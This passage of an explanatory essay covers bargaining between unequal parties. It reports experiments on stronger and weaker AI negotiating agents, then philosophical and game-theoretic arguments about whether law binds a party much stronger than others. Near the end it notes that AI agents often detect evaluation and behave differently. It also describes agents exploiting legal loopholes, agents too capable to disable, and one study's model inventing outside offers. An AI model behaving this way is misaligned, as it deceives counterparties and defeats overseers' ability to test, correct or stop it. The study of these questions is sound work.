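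An agent's attitude to risk also affects which deals it will accept. Someone who wants only to survive would gladly swap a small chance of controlling everything for a small but certain share. Tomasik also describes an agent for which doubling its resources would quadruple their value. It would prefer a 50% chance of everything to a guaranteed half, because the gamble is worth twice as much to it. He thinks such agents are rare.

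To reach a deal, both sides must also roughly agree on each side's chance of winning a fight. If each believed it had an 80% chance, each would demand a deal worth at least 80 to it. On Tomasik's curve, a compromise worth 80 to the ecologists is worth at most 45 to the welfarists, so they would fight.

Tomasik accepts that such compromises reward power, and he sees no way to avoid this. They also depend on the stronger side keeping its word, which he thinks would be especially hard to ensure once one side controlled everything.

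## What happens when stronger AI models negotiate with weaker ones

A stronger AI model could help both sides of a negotiation by finding good deals that a weaker one would miss. It could also take a larger share for its own principal. When F and W are sure to agree and only the price is open, skill just moves money from one to the other. Skill can also enlarge the surplus in other cases, because less skilled agents sometimes reject good offers, and when a contract has several terms they may settle on a combination that suits neither side.

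Suppose agents A and B could create a surplus of 40, but two weak agents achieve only 28 on average because some of their talks fail. These invented figures show what might happen if one or both principals switched to a stronger model:

| Agents | Average surplus | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both weak | 28 | 14 | 14 |
| A strong, B weak | 36 | 26 | 10 |
| Both strong | 39 | 19.5 | 19.5 |

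When only A switches, the total rises by 8 but B loses 4. B would have to keep more than 14 of the 36, or about 39%, to be better off than before. If B then switches too, its gain nearly doubles and A's falls. In the earlier example, the lawyers were pure waste when both F and W hired them. Here, both sides end up ahead if the better agents are cheap enough, though A does best if B's agent stays weak.

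In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues studied more than 5,000 games with over 30 models, in which agents divided up items, negotiated a treaty or agreed on a shared budget. The researchers ranked the models by their scores on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. More capable agents made the joint result more efficient, but they also took more from weaker agents. Some models already on the market were capable enough to shift from fair to exploitative play. The researchers conclude that choosing a more capable agent doesn't guarantee an outcome in which nobody loses.

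Calling an outcome exploitative requires a standard of fairness. A Princeton senior thesis with the same title, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), used Nash's solution as the standard for the items and the treaty, a natural choice because it describes a bargain between equally skilled parties. For the shared budget, the standard was that each party pays according to how much it benefits.

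The type of game also mattered, though it isn't clear how. Zhang and colleagues report that treaty bargaining remained more stable than the other two games when the models' capabilities differed, while the thesis found some of its strongest signs of exploitation in treaties. Giving a model more computing power for reasoning did not reliably improve its results. According to another version of the abstract of *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, more capability did not always help in highly competitive games.

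### Anthropic's marketplace

Most experiments on AI bargaining use imaginary goods. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used the belongings of 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office. In December 2025, Anthropic's AI model Claude interviewed each of them for under ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Each participant had a budget of $100. The agents then posted listings and haggled on Slack, a workplace messaging service, without consulting the participants.

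Anthropic ran four copies of the market at the same time. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants didn't know that the models differed or which market was real. After participants filled in a survey, Anthropic revealed that one of the all-Opus markets was real, and the participants exchanged the goods. Agents in that market had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

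The table shows the effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that an item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
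| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

The median price was $12, so a few dollars mattered. Opus sold a lab-grown ruby for $65, while Haiku sold the same ruby for $35. Opus had asked for $60 and several buyers bid the price up, while Haiku had asked for $40 and let a buyer talk it down. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku represented the same seller.

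These price differences only shift money between people. The extra deals Opus agents closed don't show that Opus enlarged the surplus, because Haiku agents may otherwise have made those deals. The real market had 186 deals, and the other three markets averaged about 199, even though two of them included Haiku agents. These totals are therefore no evidence that stronger agents increased trade overall. The number of deals is also a poor measure of surplus because a deal may add little value, as when one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had.

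The participants barely noticed the gap, giving deals by Opus agents an average fairness rating of 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06, on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). These averages may hide unfair deals, because if the two ends of the scale stood for buyer and seller, an agent that charged too much when selling and paid too little when buying would still average about 4.

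The survey's rankings are more informative. Participants ranked everything their agents had bought and sold in each market. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 52 people finished the survey, so it could have missed a modest difference. But Anthropic reasonably worries that people with weaker agents might not realise they are worse off.

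Telling an agent to bargain hard did not help either. Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from the higher asking prices they had given in their interviews. Aggressive buyers paid no less. But in Liang and Xu's supply-chain experiment, the patience assigned to an agent in its instructions had a large effect on its share. Perhaps instructions work better when they give an agent specific terms to hold out for than when they only describe a bargaining style.

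The results may not carry over to other markets. The participants were Anthropic employees who volunteered to trade with colleagues, and one asked his agent to come across as nice and not as a haggler. Anthropic also warns that Opus agents may have found better opportunities, in which case the estimated effect on prices is too large. But nobody was trying hard to exploit anyone else, so a commercial market could produce larger gaps.

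### Shopping with a weaker agent

An agent selling for a shop has more reason to press its advantage than an agent acting for a colleague. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) simulated purchases of electronics, vehicles and homes with nine models, from GPT-3.5 to o3. They used real products and retail prices, but GPT-4o estimated what each product cost the seller. Only the seller's agent knew this cost. The buyer's agent had a spending limit and was told to get the lowest price it could.

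Zhu and colleagues treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and compared it with three weaker ones. For each pair of models, the table covers 39 negotiations that ended in a deal. The discount is measured from the retail price, and the last column compares the average price with the price two R1 agents agreed on.

| Buyer | Seller | Average discount | Change in average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | R1 | 6.1% | – |
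| GPT-3.5 | R1 | 3.0% | +2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | R1 | 3.1% | +2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1 | 5.1% | +1% |
| R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14% |
| R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | −8% |
| R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −7% |

Buyers with the two weakest models paid 2% more, losing about half the discount that R1 would have got them. Sellers with weak models lost even more. Zhu and colleagues say they earned 9.5% less on average, but this is a difference in price, not profit. If a product retails at 100 and costs the seller 80, a 6% discount leaves a profit of 14 and a 17% discount leaves only 3. The average price in these negotiations was around $1.4 million, so the price changes mostly reflect expensive homes.

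The table includes only completed deals, so it shows how a capability gap shifts the surplus but not whether it affects the number of deals. Across the full experiment, o3 got the best prices but completed fewer deals than average. As a seller, GPT-4.1 got good prices and made enough sales to earn 13.3 times the total profit of GPT-3.5. Some refusals were correct, however, because Zhu and colleagues deliberately included buyers whose budgets were below the seller's cost.

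Weak agents also harmed their own side through mistakes. As buyers, Qwen2.5-7B went over budget 11.8% of the time and GPT-3.5 did so 6.3% of the time. As sellers, they accepted prices below cost 7.9% and 5.8% of the time. Newer models mostly did better, but their error rates did not track bargaining strength. o3 and o4-mini, both strong bargainers, went over budget almost 3% of the time, compared with 0.4% for GPT-4o-mini. All the overspending happened when the budget was below the retail price, so it affected the buyers with the least to spend.

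Some buyers with more money made a different mistake and paid above the retail price. This often happened after the seller's agent asked for the buyer's budget early in the conversation. The buyer's agent revealed it, despite instructions not to unless necessary. The seller then moved its price towards that figure and the buyer accepted. Neither DeepSeek model did this as a buyer, nor did GPT-4.1, o3 or o4-mini.

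Even without revealing their budgets, agents bargained less when they had more to spend. The average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller at the highest budgets than at the lowest. A principal might therefore do better by giving its agent a budget below the true limit. But if that budget is too low, the agent may reject a good deal or keep haggling without success. Qwen2.5-7B in particular often kept asking for reductions after the seller had stated its lowest price, until the talks reached the 30-round limit.

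### When a better model is not a better bargainer

Zhu and colleagues also compared six sizes of Qwen2.5 and found that larger versions got better prices as both buyers and sellers. General ability is a less reliable guide to bargaining skill when the models come from different companies. Shah and colleagues found capable models that bargained poorly in some respect, as did *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) and *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025).

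Ríos and colleagues had six models negotiate over an item that cost the seller 40 and was worth 60 to the buyer. Each model played 120 games in each role. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to beat its opponents in both roles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the second-best seller but a poor buyer. GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both roles, although it scores close to GPT-4.1 on general benchmarks. A company that picked its agent based on those benchmarks could get a worse bargainer than it expected. Liang and Xu likewise found that which company made a model can matter more than how capable the model is.

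The size of the surplus, meaning the gap between the buyer's and seller's values, also affected which side did better. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 negotiated with itself, the seller did better when the surplus was below about 50, and the buyer did better above that. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the switch came at about 65. A model may therefore do better than its opponent in small deals but worse in large ones, even in the same role.

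Opening offers correlated strongly with final prices (0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini). Sellers' opening offers clustered around a few figures, such as 50, even though their costs varied between 20 and 40. Ríos and colleagues treat this as a sign of anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first number mentioned. If so, a principal with a weaker model might protect itself by setting the opening price instead of letting the model choose it.

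Models can also fail to use their advantages. In Shah and colleagues' simulated house sale, o4-mini made its sharpest concessions as a buyer when it had a strong outside option and little time pressure. It also invented outside offers in 7% of negotiations, compared with 3% for people. Shah and colleagues conclude that better models don't negotiate better. But each of their small models negotiated against a copy of itself, so we can't tell from their results what happens when a strong model faces a weak one.

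Cosentino and colleagues looked more closely at why an agent might fail to benefit from an advantage. Their agents negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date and warranty, and each agent cared about some terms more than others. In some games, one or both agents also received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. A seller that knew the buyer badly wanted fast delivery could offer it in return for a higher price.

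The agents' written reasoning shows that they understood the list, but they didn't use it that way. When only the seller had the list, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither had it. The seller often gave the buyer what it wanted without getting enough in return. When both had lists, their combined score rose slightly, from 1.096 to 1.148, on a scale where each side's ideal result counts as 1. Cosentino and colleagues then made the agents write down, before each offer, what they would give and ask for. The offers looked more strategic, but the final deals were no more efficient.

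In that experiment, more information increased the surplus slightly, but buyers gained and sellers lost whichever side received it. A weak buyer might therefore have less to fear than theory suggests from a seller's agent that understands it well, as long as that agent is accommodating. This protection would disappear if companies trained their agents to bargain harder. There are also signs that models can bargain well. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 matched or outperformed trained business-school students in cases from a negotiation course.

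### How old the tested models are

AI models change quickly, so the age of the evidence matters. The table lists the models in these experiments with their release dates.

| Experiment | Models | Released | Did different models face each other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini | 2022 to April 2025 | Yes |
| Shah and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, o4-mini | July 2024 to April 2025 | No |
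| Cosentino and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B | January and April 2025 | No |
| Ríos and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | May 2024 to September 2025 | Yes |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 | October and November 2025 | Yes |

By October 2026, even the newest of these models was almost a year old. Yao and colleagues used later models in their hold-up experiments, with mixed results. As buyers, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol made full use of their leverage over suppliers that had already invested. The sellers in the car sale were far more accommodating, but Yao and colleagues told their agents to maximise profit, and their game was much simpler.

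The smaller models of the same generation still wasted much of their bargaining power, while the large ones had become willing to use an advantage, so a gap between them remained. But neither large model negotiated with a small one, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a person using a small model would lose to someone using a large one.

### Who would have the weaker agent

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin et al., 2025) describes three kinds of unequal access to AI agents. Some people may have no agent, some may have a worse one, and some may have fewer. The number of agents matters because a company with thousands can approach many suppliers at once and compare their offers. Several weaker agents can sometimes outperform one stronger agent, but the benefit shrinks if the weaker agents are all alike.

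Sharp and colleagues expect basic agents to become widely available while companies charge more for stronger ones. Cheaper computing might narrow the gap in intelligence between agents without giving everyone the same access to the useful data and services that platforms control. People with few alternatives may also depend most on their agents, so a weak agent would hurt them more.

Even a weaker agent might be better than none. The experiments with unequal models compare people with weak agents to people with strong ones, not to people who bargain for themselves. Someone who dislikes haggling or has no time for it could gain from a Haiku agent, even if it gets worse prices than an Opus agent would. Sharp and colleagues think agents could reduce inequality if they give ordinary people help that only the wealthy can afford now.

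### Publicly funded agents

Krier wants governments or charities to fund basic agents, which he compares to the public defenders who represent people who can't afford a lawyer. Another option is to give people vouchers, modelled on Sweden's school vouchers, so that they can choose their own provider. He would spend generously on agents for democratic decisions, healthcare and education, but not on agents for disputes over parking or lawn ornaments.

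That distinction could leave out many of the deals where a weak agent costs people money. It might not cover W's dispute with F over noise, or buying a car. Krier also suggests giving everyone an allowance of computing power to use as they like, which would avoid the problem.

Sharp and colleagues discuss a similar idea called universal basic agency, which treats access to a good enough agent as a matter of justice. They leave open how good the agent should be and whether the state should run it or subsidise private agents. They also warn that a single government-backed provider could lock people in and weaken competition.

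Krier argues for basic agents without testing them, but the shopping experiment gives some indirect evidence. Buyers using Qwen2.5-7B paid an R1 seller 2% more than R1 buyers did, and those using Qwen2.5-14B paid 1% more. Replacing a GPT-3.5 seller with Qwen2.5-14B against an R1 buyer cut the loss from 14% to 7%. So a better basic agent can help even when the other side's agent remains stronger, but it would have to keep improving because its value depends on the agent it faces.

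### Matching agents of similar ability

Another remedy is to pair agents with others of similar ability. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) raises the possibility of using credentials to do this. None of the experiments above tested matching as a policy, but some included both equal and unequal pairs. In Project Deal, the average price was $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus and $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku. These averages may cover different goods, so the difference could overstate the benefit of matching.

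Weak agents matched with each other can make bad deals. The baseline models that Liang and Xu paired with copies of themselves sometimes agreed to contracts that lost one side money. In the invented example at the start of this section, B would prefer a weak partner, because it gets 14 with another weak agent and only 10 with a strong one. But the total surplus is 28 with the weak partner, down from 36 with the strong one, and if weak agents wasted much more than that, B would be better off with the strong partner.

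Often the two sides also have no one else to be matched with. A customer who wants a particular house has to deal with its seller, whatever agent the seller uses. A matching rule would then have to make the seller use a weaker agent or give the customer a stronger one. Giving the customer a stronger agent would preserve more of the surplus, but someone would have to pay for it and make sure it acted in the customer's interest.

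### Disclosure and spending limits

Participants in Project Deal did not notice their disadvantage, so telling people how capable the agents are might help. Pattison and colleagues instead want agents to identify themselves and whom they represent, and online platforms to reveal which agents they block or restrict. A shopper would then learn that the shop was using an agent, but not that it was far better at bargaining.

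A label showing an agent's capability could help a shopper decide, before a purchase, whether to switch to a better agent or compare more shops. But if the shop could see the label too, its agent would know which shoppers to exploit. Sharp and colleagues suggest comparing free and premium agents in standard tests and in controlled contests with each other. Publishing the results would help people choose an agent without revealing its capability in each negotiation. But if agents also had to disclose which model they ran on, a shop could look up that model's results.

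Preventing some of the losses doesn't require a stronger model. If an agent can pay only through software that rejects any price above its budget, it cannot exceed that budget, however weak it is. Similar software could stop a seller's agent from accepting a price below cost. Neither would stop a buyer's agent from spending its whole budget on something it could have bought for less.

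## Whether law needs a rough balance of power

A court can hold W to a contract because it has more force behind it than W does, and it can hold F to a contract only while it also has more force than F. Once F is stronger than the court, F will obey the law only when it chooses to, unless someone else enforces it. A long line of philosophers has argued that people accept law because they are roughly equal in strength, and that a party much stronger than everyone else would therefore have no reason to accept it.

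### The argument from rough equality

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes starts by claiming that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others. Everyone is therefore in danger, and nobody can end the danger by defeating the others. Each person has a reason to stop taking what they like if others do the same, and to set up a ruler with enough force to hold everyone to the agreement.

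Hobbes also wrote that someone with irresistible power would have had no reason to make such an agreement and could have ruled everyone at will. The ruler Hobbes proposes is in much the same position once in power. So for Hobbes, equality among the subjects gives them a reason to create law, but the ruler can enforce it only by being stronger than they are. F could be far stronger than W and still live under law, provided the ruler was stronger than F.

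David Hume took the argument further in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought humanity would require us to treat them gently, but justice would not apply to them and they could own nothing that we wanted. Hume saw property rules as useful conventions, and we would gain nothing by following them with such creatures. He added that Europeans' superiority over Native Americans had tempted them to throw off justice and even humanity. He thought women, by contrast, could usually win a share of men's rights by breaking up the men's alliance against them.

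David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) treats morality as the terms that self-interested people would accept for their mutual benefit. He argues that everyone can expect to benefit from cooperation only if their abilities are roughly equal or complement each other. Otherwise, one party may do best by coercing another and so have no reason to refrain. Because complementary abilities are enough, a strong party may still gain from cooperating with a weak one whose abilities it needs. Models of trade with a dominant AI examine this case.

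Gauthier also saw a limit to what coercion can achieve. He imagined masters who free their slaves in return for continued service, which would spare the masters the work of coercion and the slaves the suffering it causes. Once free, the former slaves would have no reason to keep serving. Gauthier therefore argued that a rational bargain must not start from what one side has gained by coercing the other. But the former slaves might keep serving if the masters could easily enslave them again.

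Brian Barry rejected this approach, which he called justice as mutual advantage, in *Theories of Justice* (1989). He argued that justice matters most where power is most unequal, so a theory that withdraws its protection there is not a theory of justice. He proposed instead that rules are just if everyone could reasonably accept them, however little power they have. Martha Nussbaum made a related objection in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) on behalf of animals and people with severe disabilities.

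These critics are mainly concerned with what the strong owe the weak. F could agree that it owes W a quiet night and still run its machines. Barry answers that people want to be able to justify their conduct to others. An agent with that motive would treat the violation of W's right as a reason not to run the machines, but a purely self-interested agent would not.

Peter Vanderschraaf defended mutual advantage in *Justice as Mutual Advantage and the Vulnerable* (2011) by giving an example in which people who benefit from cooperating with each other can adopt a convention that also protects those who contribute nothing. Each contributor then has a reason to protect them, because a contributor who didn't would lose the cooperation of the other contributors. F's equals could protect W in this way, but they could also adopt a convention that ignored W, so self-interest doesn't guarantee this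 protection.

### When F takes and when it pays

Let *K* be what F expects to lose by running its machines without W's consent. Suppose the fine for doing so is 200, F's lawyers can keep the chance of paying it to 30%, and the case costs F 20 either way. Then *K* is 0.3 × 200 + 20 = 80. Better lawyers who cut the chance to 10% would lower *K* to 40, while retaliation by W or its allies would raise it.

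W again holds the right to quiet and loses 60 from noise, while F gains 100 from running its machines at night. F will run them without consent whenever *K* is below 100, and it will never pay W more than *K* for permission. The table assumes that any fine goes to the state, so W receives nothing if F runs the machines without consent.

| *K* | Result without a deal (F, W) | Possible price | W's best result |
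|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0, 0 | 60 to 100 | 40 |
| 80 | 20, −60 | 0 to 80 | 20 |
| 40 | 60, −60 | 0 to 40 | −20 |
| 0 | 100, −60 | 0 | −60 |

The machines can run by agreement in the first three rows and run without one in the last, so the efficient outcome, a noisy night, occurs however weak the law is. But if *K* is below 60, W is not fully compensated, because F will not pay enough to cover W's loss. If W insists on 60, F runs the machines without paying, so a self-interested W would accept less rather than have the noise and no payment.

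W may make a loss well before *K* falls to 60. When *K* is just above 100, F cannot credibly threaten to take the night, and equally skilled bargainers settle at 80. Once *K* drops just below 100, the threat becomes credible and they settle at about 50. A small fall in the expected penalty can therefore turn W's profit of 20 into a loss of 10.

So W doesn't have to be as strong as F to keep its right, because the balance that matters is between F and everyone who would act against it. *K* has to exceed 100, but others can supply all of it. Suppose each of 20 neighbours can make F lose 6 by refusing to deal with it, and loses 1 itself by doing so. Together they raise *K* by 120, which is enough to protect W. But each would rather leave the boycott to the others unless it expects to need the same help later.

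Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006) likewise argue in *Economics of Conflict* that, without a higher authority, parties can rely only on contracts they can enforce themselves by credibly threatening force.

### Why the strong may be unable to sell restraint

In the 140 version, a quiet night is efficient. If *K* is below 100, F still takes the night. W then loses 40 more than F gains, and whatever F spends on lawyers or fighting adds to the waste. W could instead pay F to stay quiet. If *K* is 40, F nets 60 by taking the night, so any payment between 60 and 140 would leave both better off. As before, the deal works only if F keeps its word.

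W can sometimes avoid having to trust F by paying later. If W pays each morning after a quiet night, F has already done its part, and the courts can make W, the weaker party, pay. This works only if W's money is safe from F. If F could take that money as easily as it ignores the noise law, W would have nothing to offer.

If F needs the money in advance, for instance to reschedule its work, it may still keep its word to protect later payments. Suppose *K* is zero, and W pays 120 every evening but stops for good if F cheats. F gets 120 every night if it stays honest. If it cheats, it gets 220 that night and 100 on each later night. F does at least as well by staying honest if its discount factor per night is at least 100/120, or about 0.83. If F expects W to run out of money soon, it has less reason to stay honest.

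Applying this problem to governments, Daron Acemoglu argued in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003) that rulers cannot bind themselves, since no outside body can force them to honour a contract. This prevents the Coase theorem from working in politics. If it did work, a society would choose efficient policies whoever was in power, because those who lost from a bad policy could pay the rulers to change it. For example, a dictator who is ruining the economy might agree to step down in return for a pension. But if he steps down first, the new government has no reason to pay him, and if the citizens pay first, he has no reason to leave.

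A laboratory experiment in *The Political Coase Theorem* broadly supports this argument. Outcomes were better when participants had more ways to commit themselves, even when some could commit more than others, and even when they first had to redistribute political power.

Unequal force therefore takes away W's compensation first. It also makes the outcome inefficient when quiet is worth more than noise and F cannot credibly promise to stay quiet.

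### How shifting power leads to fighting

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states fight despite the losses war causes. Suppose A has a 70% chance of winning a prize worth 100, and a war would cause each side losses worth 10. A expects 60 from fighting and B expects 20, so both would prefer any division that gives A between 60 and 80. Fearon's main explanations for war were that each side may hide its strength or be unable to commit to respecting the division later.

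Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* shows that sides can fight even when they know each other's strength exactly. In an invented example, A and B have 100 to divide today and a total of 900 to divide in later periods. A fight today would destroy 100 of the combined 1,000 and give the winner the rest. A would win 70% of the time, so fighting is worth 630 to A and 270 to B.

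A deal would save the 100 that a fight destroys, but nobody can enforce promises about the future. B could fight over the 900 tomorrow, which would also destroy 100, so B will insist on at least what it could expect from that fight. The most B can credibly offer A today is the rest.

| B's chance of winning tomorrow | Value to B of fighting tomorrow | Most B can credibly offer A | Can they avoid a fight today? |
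|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 240 | 760 | Yes |
| 40% | 320 | 680 | Yes |
| 50% | 400 | 600 | No |
| 70% | 560 | 440 | No |

A needs at least 630. B would promise more, but A knows that B will soon be strong enough to break the promise. Powell proves that bargaining must break down when one side's value from fighting rises by more than the surplus from a deal. In the example, the surplus is 100, so A fights if B's value from fighting will rise from 270 to more than 370. This happens if B's chance of winning tomorrow is above about 46%.

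Powell notes that loans or outside aid could help, because B could then pay A more today. But a lender would need some way to collect the debt once B was strong.

A strong party may also turn down an efficient investment because it would strengthen the weaker one. Suppose a ruler has an income of 100 this year and could invest 20 of it to raise next year's income from 100 to 150. Whoever is in power next year will take all of next year's income. The ruler has an 80% chance of staying in power, so it expects 180 over the two years without the investment and 200 with it. But if investing would cut that chance to 50%, the ruler would expect 155 and would not invest. F might likewise refuse a profitable deal with W if the money would help W catch up.

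The evidence for Powell's explanation is limited. A quarter of civil wars last at least ten years, and Fearon doubts that fighters still badly misjudge each other's strength after that long. He and David Laitin studied 30 randomly selected civil wars and found that changes in foreign support for one side were associated with the end of a war. Powell thinks the strongest statistical evidence comes from American state politics, where parties that expect to lose power make their policies harder to reverse. But those parties operate under strong institutions, so their behavior is a poor guide to what happens without such institutions.

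Powell also sees a reason to doubt that power often shifts enough, since a side that is falling behind can spend more of its resources on arms. Advances in AI might produce larger shifts than that side could offset, but this is speculation.

### When the weaker side gains ground

Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, found that poorer sides in a conflict often improve their position relative to richer ones, because they have reason to put more of their resources into fighting. They lose little by producing less and can gain a share of what the richer side produces.

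How much they gain depends on how decisive the conflict is. Economists often write F's chance of winning as

*Fᵐ* / (*Fᵐ* + *Wᵐ*),

where *F* and *W* are what each side spends on force. A higher *m* makes an advantage in spending more decisive. Suppose F starts with 90 and W with 10, and each divides its resources between production and force. They then share everything they have produced in proportion to their chances of winning. If each side makes its best choice given what the other does, these are the results:

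| *m* | F's spending on force | W's spending on force | Total output | W's income | W's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.6 | 10 | 68.4 | 21.6 | 32% |
| 2 | 22.4 | 10 | 67.6 | 11.2 | 17% |
| 4 | 19.2 | 10 | 70.8 | 4.8 | 7% |

W spends everything it has on force. When *m* is 1, W more than doubles its resources, while F drops from 90 to about 47. When *m* is 4, W's share drops below the 10% it started with. Force uses up about 30% of the total resources in both cases.

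W's ability to resist can give F a reason to accept law, even if the two sides would still be very unequal. When *m* is 1, F could give W 22 under an enforceable agreement and keep 78, instead of the 47 it would get from conflict.

But W's spending has to make a difference. If one unit of F's spending were as effective as 99 of W's, F would need to spend only about 3 on force when *m* is 1. W would end up with about 3 of its original 10, even if it put everything into resistance. This is close to the position of Hume's creatures, and a large enough gap in capability could put people in that position too.

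Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998) found support for the paradox of power in laboratory experiments. In the model in *The paradox of power revisited*, however, the paradox holds only within a group. Less productive members have an advantage in fights over shares because they give up less by arming, but more productive groups can mobilise more resources against other groups.

A large advantage does not guarantee peace either. In *Unequal power and the dynamics of rivalry*, Mehlum and Moene (2016) model contests in which incumbents and challengers can change places. They show that unequal power can make these conflicts more severe, and that a side can end up worse off because it needs fewer resources to fight.

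### Making law bind capable AI agents

If F is an AI agent, it may be hard to punish, and the threat of punishment may not deter it. Kolt lists possible sanctions, such as disabling an agent, banning it from certain activities, confiscating its assets and destroying it. Developers may resist building in sanctions that would cost them business. People may also be unable to disable an agent more capable than they are. Even if they could, the threat might not deter an agent with motives very different from those of a person or company.

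Developers could also design agents that respect the law for its own sake. Kolt draws on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who held that people in a well-functioning legal system use its rules to judge their own and others' conduct. An agent that did this would respect W's right even if *K* were zero, so the law would not depend on a balance of force. Kolt considers it an open question whether anyone can build such an agent. Tests may not settle it, because AI agents often detect when someone is evaluating them and behave differently.

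An agent could still harm W even if it never breaks the law. Kolt quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagines giving an AI system all the world's financial information and laws and telling it to make as much profit as it legally can. Schneier expects it to find loopholes, including some that people would never notice.

AI agents could also enforce the law against others. They might detect nearly every violation, which would raise *K* for everyone if they enforced the law evenly. But Kolt warns that the companies behind these agents could direct them to enforce some laws and ignore others. If F controlled the enforcers, it could break the law freely while W faced a penalty for every minor offence. Advanced agents might also write laws that weaker parties could not follow in practice, for example by requiring precautions against more risks than any person could monitor.

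Corporations are a partial precedent, since they are more powerful than individuals and influence the laws that govern them. Kolt considers the law's record with such organisations mixed. Governments can at least fine or dissolve a corporation, but they may not be able to do the same to the most capable AI agents.

### Deals made before anyone knows who will be strong

If law may not bind whoever becomes strongest, rivals could make a deal before they know who that will be. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers such deals before an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI would rapidly speed up its own development. In its main example, either the United States or China will gain a decisive advantage. Without a deal, the winner gets 10,000 units of resources and the loser gets 1.

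Both countries value resources on a logarithmic scale, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 100 to 1,000. At even odds, each values the gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units. If each receives that minimum, 9,800 units remain to divide. More generally, a country with a chance *p* of winning needs at least 10⁴ᵖ units to accept a deal.

| Stronger side's chance of winning | Least the stronger side accepts | Least the weaker side accepts | Surplus |
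|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Even a clear favourite would accept an equal split, as long as its chance of winning was no more than about 92%.

Forethought argues that both sides should make the deal early. If the odds are even today but news tomorrow will make one side a 90% favourite, the surplus will fall from 9,800 to 6,016 whichever side the news favours. Forethought proves in an appendix that the surplus shrinks on average, whatever the starting odds. If the two sides would split the surplus equally whenever they made a deal, the stronger side would have a reason to wait, but the weaker side can offer it a larger share to settle now.

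These gains depend on at least one side disliking risk. If an AI agent that valued every unit equally replaced one country, then at even odds it would need about 5,000 units to accept a deal. Its rival would still accept 100, so the surplus would fall from 9,800 to about 4,900. If both sides valued every unit equally, sharing would create no surplus. But the calculation leaves out losses from a race or a war, which could give even two such agents a reason to make a deal.

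Once one side is ahead, it has a strong reason to break the agreement. Forethought suggests that the two sides could maintain the balance of power, and with it the deal, by growing at the same pace and retaliating against small violations. They could also build a joint military controlled by AI, like Hobbes's ruler, but it would have to stay stronger than either of them. Or each could install AI systems that enforce the terms even against their owner. Those systems might hold a much stronger side to the agreement, but the other side would have to verify that they worked.

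Forethought is more hopeful than not that some mixture of these would work, but it warns that one side might develop decisive technology in secret. Powell's result also suggests that a side that saw itself falling behind and did not trust the agreement would have a reason to attack while it still could. A shorter agreement would be easier to sign, but the stronger side could demand better terms when it expired, so both might race to be ahead by then.

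Individuals could also trade claims to future wealth before they know what those claims will be worth. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. Forethought suggests capping the share of future resources that people can trade away, perhaps at 10%.

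Early deals give the least help to the parties that most need protection. In the model, the surplus from a deal approaches zero as one side becomes certain to win, so a party with almost no chance of winning has almost nothing to offer. Two rivals of similar strength could insure each other against defeat, but neither would gain by including a party that was sure to lose.

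## When a much stronger AI would still trade

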